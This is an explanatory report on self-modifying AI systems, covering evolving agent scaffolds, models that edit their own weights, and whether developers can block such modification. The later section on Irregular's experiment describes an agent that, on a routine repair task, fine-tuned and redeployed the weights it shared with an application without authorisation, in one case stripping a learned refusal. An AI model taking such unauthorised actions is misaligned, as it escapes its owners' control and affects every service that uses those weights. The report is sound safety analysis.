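A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can modify both parts. At the start, the task agent makes one call to a frozen model and returns the answer. The meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. It must decide what to improve, a step that o1 handled in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It can rewrite its own instructions, tools and memory. In the main experiments, the tests, the model and the rule for choosing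 which earlier version to build on stayed fixed.

This freedom brought no advantage on Polyglot, where the score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about the same improvement as before. Zhang and colleagues then tried two tasks outside ordinary software work. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and the robot learns by trying to increase that score. During the search, the formula had to make the robot walk forwards. In the final test, the agent had to write a new formula to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

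They ran each system five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median test scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
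| Darwin Gödel Machine, procedure written for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, procedure adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The model inside it may already have been a reasonable reviewer. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so after the rise to 0.710, 0.21 is a better estimate than 0.71 of how much the system improved at judging papers.

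The formatting problem also affects the comparison with a fixed modifier. In most of its runs, the fixed modifier failed to solve the problem within 100 rounds. But its meta agent had only a one-line instruction and no way of improving it, and a programmer who looked at the output would probably have found the fault quickly. The robot results are more informative because the fixed modifier did make progress there, from 0.060 to 0.213, though it fell well short of 0.372.

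### What people could do instead

The most useful row for this report's question is the one in which people adapted the procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a prompt that tells a model how to diagnose failures, and the original prompt deals with bug reports and hidden tests. For the new tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced those parts with a description of the task, the task agent's code and a report of its results. With this prompt, the median score went from 0.0 to 0.590 in paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 in robot reward design.

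The hyperagents' medians are higher, but neither difference is statistically significant. With five runs each, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Zhang and colleagues use can give a *p*-value below 0.05 only if the same system scores higher in all five pairings, so the result doesn't establish that the two systems are equally good. The hyperagents nearly always found formulas that made the robot jump, while the adapted system often got stuck on formulas that made it stand tall.

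The coding agent in the adapted version still rewrites itself, so the comparison tests only whether the system must also be able to rewrite the procedure that chooses the improvements. On this evidence it doesn't need to, provided that people adapt the procedure to each new kind of task. The editable procedure saved them that work, which could be very valuable to a company with hundreds of different tasks and few engineers.

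A further experiment separates the effect of having a good modifier from the effect of having one that keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Each then spent 50 rounds improving a task agent that graded solutions to math olympiad problems, a task the meta agent had not been evolved on.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
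|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Although the frozen meta agents couldn't modify themselves during this test, they did far better than the starting meta agent. The task agents again began at 0.0 because of a formatting failure. So a fixed modifier can work well if it is a good one, and Zhang and colleagues had used self-modification to get theirs.

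The evolved meta agents had gained a log of every version's scores and a memory for notes. According to one note, version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. Programmers could have written both features themselves, but nobody had told the system that it needed them.

After 200 rounds with free self-modification, hyperagents that started from scratch scored 0.610 on the grading task, and those that started from the evolved agents scored 0.640, which isn't a significant difference. The head start mattered less when the system had more time. Zhang and colleagues also gave an evolved meta agent a strong grader designed by people, and the agent raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. This result is a more realistic measure of what self-modifying systems can add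 to good existing work.

### A good agent can be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents largely by their test scores, assuming that a good programmer will also be good at producing better programmers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by correlating each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, a similar system that always builds on its best agent. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

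Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its family, pooling its results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 7, so the family solves 27 of 60, or 45 per cent. Agent B solves only 9 of 20, but its children solve 12 and 13, which gives 34 of 60, or 57 per cent. The new system is more likely to choose B as the next parent, although A itself solves more tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a system with perfect knowledge of a family's prospects could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's proof-based machine.

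The pooled score had a correlation of 0.778 with later success when agents with more test results carried more weight. When all agents carried equal weight, its correlation was slightly higher than those of the two alternatives on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444) and much higher on Polyglot (0.873 against 0.357 and 0.274).

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can drop an unpromising one early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. With 800 tests and the same starting agent, it solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing was much clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine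 1,231.

In a longer run with GPT-5 mini on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then compared the resulting agent with SWE-agent, a leading coding agent designed by people, on the related SWE-bench Lite. With the same model in both, the evolved agent solved 49.0 per cent of the tasks and SWE-agent 47.6. On the 207 tasks that hadn't been part of its development, the evolved agent solved only one more than SWE-agent, which suggests that automatic search had matched a well-designed human scaffold without clearly surpassing it.

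### Better evidence for each change

In these systems, the agent usually decides what to change after looking at a single failure, which may have been bad luck. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine, which builds on Wang and colleagues' system, adds two kinds of comparison. An agent may search for a weakness shared by two of its own attempts at different tasks, or it may compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree.

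Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose an agent has *L* parts, one of which is faulty, and each task depends on *k* of them. After one failure, any of the *k* parts could be to blame. If two tasks fail because of the same faulty part, the fault must lie among the parts that both tasks use, and the expected number of these is

1 + (*k* − 1)²/(*L* − 1)

If there are 100 parts and each task uses five, comparing two failures reduces the expected number of suspect parts from 5 to about 1.16. The chance of picking the faulty part at random rises from 20 per cent to at least 86 per cent. This depends on both failures having the same cause and on the model being able to recognise it.

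They tested the idea with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from April 2026. After 200 tests and 24 changes, the agent's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks had risen from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3 per cent with the same budget. On Polyglot, the agent's score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent. The final agent solved 93.3 per cent of the full Polyglot benchmark, or 96.9 per cent when it used the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

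Liu and colleagues' Polyglot result isn't comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7 per cent. Their best agent reads the task's test files, runs the tests after writing a solution, and makes up to five repairs. In the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent never saw the results of the tests that determined its score. Liu and colleagues state that their agents had no access to private tests, but checking and repairing an answer up to five times makes an exercise much easier, whichever tests the agent uses.

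The evolved scaffold also helped on harder work. Without further changes, the agent developed on Polyglot solved 26.7 per cent of a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which contains longer tasks, compared with 16.7 per cent for the starting agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved 13.3 per cent, less than the agent it started from.

When Liu and colleagues removed one of the two types of comparison, the Polyglot score fell to 79.7 or 74.6 per cent, depending on which one they removed. This shows that better evidence leads to better changes. However, they didn't test a version in which a fixed agent makes all the changes, so it's still unclear whether the agent has to be modifying itself.

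### An agent that works while it evolves

Ouroboros, from the same month, is a coding agent that people use for real work. When it encounters faults, it proposes changes to its own code, and a panel of models reviews each change before it takes effect. One deployed copy, named Hope, made 1,085 such changes in 161 days. In one case, Hope's reviews of its own code kept failing, and it looked as if a model was unavailable. Hope traced the fault to too much text in the review and rebuilt the part that selects which files to include.

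Ouroboros has some of the highest scores reported for any agent. With Anthropic's Opus 5, it completed 86.97 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 86.74 per cent after Razzhigaev and colleagues removed one success that had relied on a shortcut. The previous best was 83.8 per cent, from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a different model. Ouroboros also scored 90.69 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate a desktop computer, against a previous best of 90.19. On Continual Learning Bench, the test of learning across related tasks, it scored 0.2301, compared with 0.1960 for plain in-context learning with the same model.

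These scores provide little evidence about self-modification, because Razzhigaev and colleagues switched it off for the benchmarks and tested frozen versions. The results reflect the original human design and any contribution from earlier changes, and there is no version without those changes to compare them with. Hope's history can't provide that comparison either, because it covers a single agent with no control.

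When Razzhigaev and colleagues used the same model in Ouroboros and a conventional agent, the advantage disappeared. They excluded tasks from SWE-bench Pro where either agent had found the official solution. On the remaining 655, Ouroboros solved 58.2 per cent and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4 per cent. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, Ouroboros scored 78.2 per cent and Claude Code scored 78.8 per cent. The Ouroboros scaffold, which had developed partly through self-modification, performed about as well as those built by companies' engineers.

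### How much would a better model do?

All these systems depend on a frozen model, and models have improved quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests allow a direct comparison between changing the scaffold and changing the model.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
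| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, the choice of model mattered more than the evolved scaffold. The agent used o3-mini to solve tasks while it evolved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to its code. The starting agent would have scored 32.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the 30.7 per cent that the evolved agent reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds. With either Claude model, the evolved scaffold added little more than a percentage point. A good part of the gain with o3-mini may have come from a stronger model writing tools and instructions for a weaker one.

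On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model scored no higher than the older one in the starting scaffold, but the evolved scaffold tripled its score. The results probably differ between the benchmarks because the tasks do. A Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench task can require changes to several files in a large project, where an editing tool that only overwrites whole files is a serious handicap.

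Later models have also raised the scores of unmodified agents on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues put GPT-5 mini into a starting agent taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, and it solved 40 per cent of their 60 tasks. Liu and colleagues' starting agent solved 68.3 per cent with Qwen3.6. The samples and starting agents differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, Qwen3.6, a small open model, did better in an unmodified agent in 2026 than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had done in 2025 with either Claude model.

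Self-modification still added 10 points to Qwen3.6's score, and more to the scores of some other models. With the scaffold that Qwen3.6 had evolved on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 75.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 45.0 per cent with the starting scaffold. A new model may therefore need a new scaffold, written by people or agents, to perform as well as it can.

The model also affects how well self-modification works. Liu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is larger than Qwen3.6 and specialised for coding, but weaker at general reasoning. The agent's score rose only from 33.3 to 41.7 per cent. They think the specialised model could write the changes well enough but was worse at working out why the agent had failed.

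## Do models become more capable when they can change their own weights?

An agent that edits its scaffold works with ordinary code. If its editing tool puts text in the wrong place, the agent can read the tool's instructions and find the mistake. A large model's weights, however, are billions of numbers without names or comments. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares each weight to a knob. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but the optimiser turns every knob, so nobody can explain why any one knob has its particular value.

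Each ordinary training step takes two lines of mathematics:

*g* = ∇*L*(*W*)

new *W* = *W* − *ηg*

Here *L*(*W*) is the model's error on some training examples, and *g* lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program calculates *g* by working backwards through the network. The optimiser then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, with *η* setting the size of the step. The model only produces the outputs that the program scores.

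A training step that improves one skill can damage another. Suppose a toy model multiplies two inputs by the weights 2 and 3 and adds the results. It correctly answers 5 for the inputs (1, 1). Now we train it to answer 4 for the inputs (1, 0), where it answers 2. If the error is half the squared difference and the learning rate *η* is 0.5, one step raises the first weight from 2 to 3. The new answer improves from 2 to 3, but the old one goes from 5 to 6. After many such steps the weights are close to 4 and 3, and the old answer is close to 7. Weights of 4 and 1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone never changes the second weight, because the second input is 0.

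This is catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces it, but often only a few old examples are left. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) had the model generate more inputs like the old ones and record its own answers before training began. Their method then shrinks any weight change that conflicts with those answers. In five language models, it reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, and within one model family it helped larger models more.

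### Choosing what to train on

A model can influence its weights indirectly by choosing what it is trained on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* with a system called SEAL. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a short factual passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A fixed program trains a low-rank adapter on the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

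The program also trains the model to write useful lists. In each round, the model writes five lists for each of 50 passages. The program trains three copies of the model on each list and tests them, for a total of 750 short training runs. It then keeps the best list for each passage and trains the model to write similar lists. A round takes about six hours on two H100 processors, and Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds.

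| Training data | Correct after training on one passage | Correct after training on 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing, so the choice of data mattered a lot. After practice, the model wrote training data at least as useful as data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand in context, so saving them in a file for the model to read would probably have worked too.

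In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose training settings for grid puzzles, including the learning rate and how to vary the examples. After practice, its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts, up from 8. Settings designed by people worked every time, though the researchers had selected the puzzles partly because a model trained with good settings could solve them.

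SEAL only partly passes the authorship test for self-modification, because the model chooses what it learns from but the researchers chose when it trains and how the optimiser works. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself, and describes SEAL as a restricted case.

### A hundred updates in a row

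The gains in the table come from a single update. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* reports a longer test, with 100 passages in sequence. The model in that paper also selects up to ten of its 28 layers for the optimiser to change in each update. During practice, its reward rose with correct answers about the new passage and fell with any loss of accuracy on earlier ones.

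| Method | Correct just after each update | Correct on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's method, repeated | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Model chooses layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Model chooses layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty helped, but even the best version was still worse than the model that had never trained on the passages. Choosing the layers made each update work better at first, but after 100 updates it was barely better than a fixed rule.

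The method did better at learning a long document in pieces. It answered 42.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the original model answered 38.0 per cent with the whole text in its context. On documents up to twice as long, the method scored 37.0 per cent. A fixed recipe that trained the model on the whole document at once scored 41.5 per cent. These tests used only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

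### A model that edits the numbers itself

The second route uses no optimiser. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model that tended to get stuck in loops while reasoning. By changing 0.016 per cent of the smaller model's weights, Astra raised its score on the maths test MATH-500 from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* on an experiment in which they gave an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, access to its own 27 billion weights.

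The first message tells the model that the weights are its own and asks it to get better at competition maths by changing them. The model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems and a Python session in which it can read the weights and replace almost any of them, but cannot do any kind of training. It may also run the network up to 20 times to answer practice problems or to record hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The instructions tell it to submit nothing if no edit helps.

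All the edits go into a copy. The model keeps reasoning with its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit can't affect its judgement.

In one session, answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. Of the graded answers, 80.5 per cent reached this limit, while 96 per cent of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but went on for too long. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, found the largest differences in the late layers, and edited layers 56 and 48. In its tests, these edits mostly did harm. In one test, the edited copy correctly answered one question that the original had got wrong, but got six wrong that the original had got right.

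The model then moved to layer 8, near the start of the network. It averaged the hidden states for 20 finished answers and for 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the averages gave it a direction, *u*, which it scaled to length one. It changed the two grids of weights through which the layer writes its output:

new *W* = *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

This reduces the output's component along *u* by 5 per cent and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output had only two numbers and *u* pointed along the first, (10, 4) would become (9.5, 4).

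The model tested the edit with three paired comparisons, in which the original and the edited copy answered the same problems with the same random seeds. The edited copy did better by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points on sets of 20, 30 and 39 problems. After the model submitted the edit, Fan and colleagues tested it on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.038).

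### Eight sessions and three submitted edits

The larger gains came after Fan and colleagues changed the procedure. The model could now compare up to four edits in one run. After it chose one, a program outside its control tested that edit on 256 problems the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

| Session | Edit | Change in accuracy on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|
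| 1 | adds 3.0 to one setting in seven layers | +0.5 points, not significant |
| 2 | subtracts five times the output along one direction in layer 63 | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | none, after the model's own tests went badly | – |
| 5 and 6 | withdrawn after the outside test | – |
| 8 | adds 0.5 to the same setting as in session 1, in 48 layers | +6.6 points |

The setting in sessions 1 and 8 affects layers that carry a running summary of the text. According to the model's own explanation, the change makes older material fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

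The eight sessions show that the model can sometimes find a helpful edit and usually rejects unhelpful ones. They don't test whether an improved model is better at improving itself, because every session started from the original weights. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which is true of the model in use because each submitted edit replaced the one before. But the rising order could be a coincidence, since three different gains in random order would run from smallest to largest one time in six.

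It's also unclear how well the model understood what it was changing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Adding the same number in 48 layers could have come from either. The difference matters little to someone who just wants a better model, but search would probably work less well on faults without such a simple fix.

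### Did the model get better at maths?

Fan and colleagues also counted how many answers ran out of tokens. An answer that runs out while the model is still reasoning counts as wrong, so we can estimate how often the finished answers were right.

| Version | Ran out of tokens | Correct | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
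| Edit from session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The last column hardly changes. Almost all of the 6.6-point gain came from the model finishing more answers, so the edit seems to have added little or no mathematical ability. In one case, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model stopped and gave the correct answer.

A higher limit on length might have removed part of this obstacle by letting some answers finish, without changing the weights. Only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of those that reached the limit were simply long. But the higher limit would have required more computation for those answers, whereas the edit adds none per answer. SEAL's gains differ in kind because its model learned facts that it couldn't previously recall.

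### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, it's hard to know whether the model edited badly or there was no good edit to find. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault they knew could be repaired. In a copy of the model, they replaced eight rows of weights in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as normal. The copy then solved none of 200 maths problems.

The original model, running on its undamaged weights, was told only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It first identified the early layers as the likely source and tried several edits that failed. Then it compared the largest weight in each output grid with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged grid and at most 162.3 in the others. The model capped every weight in the damaged grid at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 grids from the early layers.

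| Version | Maths problems | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% | 84.3% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Repaired copy | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The model had tested its repair only on text, but the repair restored 83 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks. It restored just 56 per cent on maths. Fan and colleagues then applied the parts of the repair separately. The copy solved 55.0 per cent of the maths problems with only the damaged grid capped, and one problem in 200 with only the other 19 capped. The model had found the fault, but its unnecessary changes to the other grids lowered the maths score by 22 points.

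Here, an undamaged model repaired a copy of itself. A model that couldn't solve a single maths problem would be unlikely to complete such a session.

### What went wrong in smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same two tasks to smaller models from the same family. The model with 2 billion weights never made an edit. Ninety per cent of its code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights. In all 17 of its tests, the original solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited copy solved none, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. None of the three models repaired its damaged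 copy.

These results suggest that the ability depends on model size, but each smaller model had only one full session per task. The 27-billion-parameter model also had more chances and better conditions. Under the settings that all four sizes shared, the 27-billion-parameter model used only seven of its 20 runs because each test took so long, and it withdrew its edit. Unlike the smaller models under those settings, it used each test result to decide what to do next.

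### Compared with retraining by developers

Both routes need little computing power. The sessions that produced Fan and colleagues' best edits each took a few hours on one graphics processor, and SEAL's practice took about half a day on two. Training a new model takes specialists and a large cluster, but it produces much broader changes. Neither route has yet given a model a new general skill, such as combining the endings of made-up words.

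For a narrow fault, developers also have options that take less compute than retraining. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, wrote a fixed program that edits weights with a few standard formulas, including ones that cap extreme weights and shift the setting that the 27-billion-parameter model had changed in session 8. On one task from a weight-editing benchmark, the program scored 0.373, compared with 0.284 for the best published result from an AI agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5. On a subset of another benchmark, it scored 81.07, compared with 75.73 for GPT-6.1 Sol, though the program did worse on one category of task.

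As with self-modifying code, a fixed program can do the same work once someone knows what the work is. Yao already knew of Fan and colleagues' results, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have found the same edits without the model. Yao thinks language models are still needed to plan less clearly defined tasks. A model and a fixed program can also work well together. On 15 tasks, Kimi-K3.1 scored 10.33 when it wrote its own editing code and 65.66 when it could use Yao's program.

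Reliability is harder to compare. Two of the eight sessions produced a clear improvement, and none of the three submitted edits lowered accuracy on the new problems. But Fan and colleagues tested the improved model only on maths, so their results don't show whether its writing or coding suffered. A company that retrains a model can test all three skills before release, and could test a self-edited model the same way. In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe changes to weights as slower and more stable than changes to the scaffold, but harder to reverse. The evidence here only partly fits that description, because a single edit is easy to reverse if someone keeps the old file, and a hundred updates in a row were far from stable.

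### Models in service

As of late 2026, there is no good evidence that any widely used model changes its own weights while deployed. In November, Fan and colleagues described the normal practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it. They discuss deployed models that keep improving their own weights only as a future possibility, and recommend that a person approve each new version before anyone uses it. A company could be doing this privately, but the public examples are research experiments, mostly on small open models.

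Many users normally share the same weights, so if a deployed model changed its own weights in response to one person's problem, the change would affect everyone else. A company could avoid this by giving each customer a separate low-rank adapter, but it would then have to test thousands of slightly different models instead of one.

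## Can an AI system be prevented from modifying itself?

Companies that deploy frozen models keep them frozen by choice. Whether they could enforce that choice against a capable agent depends on design, skill and access, which people often confuse with one another.

Developers design a system for self-modification when they give it a process for changing itself, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. A system has the skill to modify itself if it can work out a change and carry it out. It has access if it can write to the files that hold its notes, code or weights and get the computer to load the new versions.

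A system can have the skill to modify itself, the access it needs, or a process designed for the purpose without having the other two. Fan and colleagues told a model with 2 billion weights to edit itself and gave it access, but most of its code failed and it never made an edit. A chatbot without tools might be able to explain weight editing perfectly but have no access to its own weights. Leaving out the designed process gives the least protection, because an agent with the skill and the access can modify itself without one.

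### The same instruction changes a tax rate or a weight

The toy processor uses the same circuits to carry out 412, which saves an answer in cell 12, and 401, which overwrites an instruction in cell 01. Full-size processors also use the same circuits to save data and to overwrite instructions. An agent repairing an online shop might run a short program that opens a file, changes a tax rate from 0.08 to 0.07 and saves the file. If that program opened a file of weights instead, it could change a weight from 0.08 to 0.07 in the same way.

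A general-purpose computer can run text editors and training programs, so an agent that can write and run code on one can edit a scaffold or train a model. To modify itself this way, the agent needs only access to its own files and enough memory and time.

Memory can be an obstacle to training. A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, but a common method of training all the weights needs about 16 bytes for each, or 432 gigabytes. A computer that can only just run the model can't train it that way. It might still train a small low-rank adapter, or change some of the model's numbers directly. The best edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment added 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers, which takes very little computation once the model has selected the edit.

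An agent's access to its own parts also depends on where they run. Many coding agents run their scaffold on the user's computer, while the model runs on a company's servers. Such an agent may be able to open the scaffold's files, but it can only exchange text with the machine that holds the weights. If the user instead downloads an open-weights model, whose weights anyone can copy, and runs it on the same computer, an equally skilled agent may be able to open both the scaffold's files and the weights.

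### Can developers withhold the skill?

Editing a scaffold takes the same skill as editing any other code, so developers can't teach a model to repair an online shop's Python code without also teaching it to repair an agent's.

Coding agents have also begun to edit weights, though this seems more specialised. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Claude Code gave a small open model new abilities by writing extra attention heads and neurons, which are working parts of a transformer, into the model's existing layers, without training it. The agent put each addition behind a gate that outputs exactly zero unless a trigger appears in the text, so the model calculates the same results as before on unrelated text. Claude Code worked from a manual of lessons from earlier sessions, but for two of five tasks the manual specified only what to compute, and the agent designed the circuit itself. The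 additions gave the model specific abilities, such as multiplication, but did not make it better in general.

Takehi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could repair a smaller model, but some critics doubt that weight editing is a new skill. Sean Goedecke argued that Astra took the same steps a human machine learning researcher would, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Matthew Honnibal, who created the language software spaCy, called the Takehi paper misleading because it mixes what a model can do by reading raw weights with what it can do by running code on them.

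If these critics are right, the skill is even harder to withhold, because an agent would need only programming and machine learning knowledge, which companies deliberately teach their models. Smaller models can read weights too, since Willison repeated one of the paper's examples with an open model on a laptop. A company could choose a model too weak to edit anything, but it would be a poor coding agent.

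### A routine repair that replaced the model

Access is therefore the most practical of the three to withhold. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes what can happen when an agent has access.

Irregular set up a system in which one copy of an open-weights model powered a coding agent and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded the same stored weights.

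The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a user might ask for a new column showing each row's rating minus 1.09, and the application had to write the matching kelp command. At first, it got none of the test queries right.

Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy new versions. It traced the incorrect outputs to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and replaced the old weights with the result. The application and future copies of the agent then ran on the new weights.

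The change passes all three tests for self-modification, but nothing in the result suggests that the agent was trying to change itself. It was repairing an application that shared its weights. Irregular defines "agentic self-modification" as changing the deployed model without an explicit instruction. That definition would also cover an agent that retrained someone else's model, but would exclude Fan and colleagues' experiment, in which the model had instructions to edit its weights.

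Whether agents chose to modify the model depended strongly on their ability and surroundings. They were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or files suggested training.

They were less reliable at completing the whole update, which is unsurprising because it takes five steps. An agent has to prepare examples, get the training to run, check the result, install the new weights and restart the service. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, the whole update would work about 33 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would work about 77 per cent of the time, so better models will make unreliability less of a barrier.

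The agent probably didn't need to change the model's weights. A short description of kelp with some examples in the application's prompt might have taught the model enough. But the agent had several ways to reach its goal and no rule about which to use.

Irregular's set-up favoured self-modification. Everything the agent needed was within reach, the application was failing completely, and the agent and the application shared the same weights. The experiments show that an ordinary maintenance instruction can lead an agent to change those weights under such conditions. They can't show how often this happens in companies, where the agent may run on someone else's servers or use a different model from the application.

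The new weights could also include changes unrelated to kelp. Irregular showed that the model could pick up sensitive information during the update and repeat it later, even when it could no longer read the source. Locking or deleting the original would then no longer protect the information. In another demonstration, the agent's update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared weights.

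Irregular points out that training a model and deploying it can each be legitimate engineering, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. An owner can prevent this by blocking the agent's access to either training or deployment.

### What write protection covers

To see how a computer blocks access, suppose we add a circuit to the toy processor that stops the machine whenever the address in a store instruction is below 20. Cells 00 to 19 can then hold a program that nothing running on the machine can alter. The early summing loop, which raised the address in its own add instruction, would fail on its first pass when it reached 401. A version with an index register would still work, because it changes only data.

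A program could get around this protection by writing new instructions into cell 50 and jumping there. A second comparison prevents this by stopping the machine if the program counter reaches 20 or more. The processor can then execute only the lower cells and write only to the upper ones.

Most modern operating systems enforce a similar rule. They divide memory into pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and normally don't allow a page to be both writable and executable at the same time. This makes it harder for attackers to insert instructions into a program's data and then run them. Just-in-time compilers can still legitimately run the code they generate by first writing it to a page and then asking the operating system to make that page executable.

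A rule that memory pages can't be writable and executable at the same time does very little to stop an AI system from modifying itself. An agent's scaffold is usually a text file that an interpreter reads as data, and weights are also data. Neither has to be in an executable page, so the agent can change both without breaking the rule.

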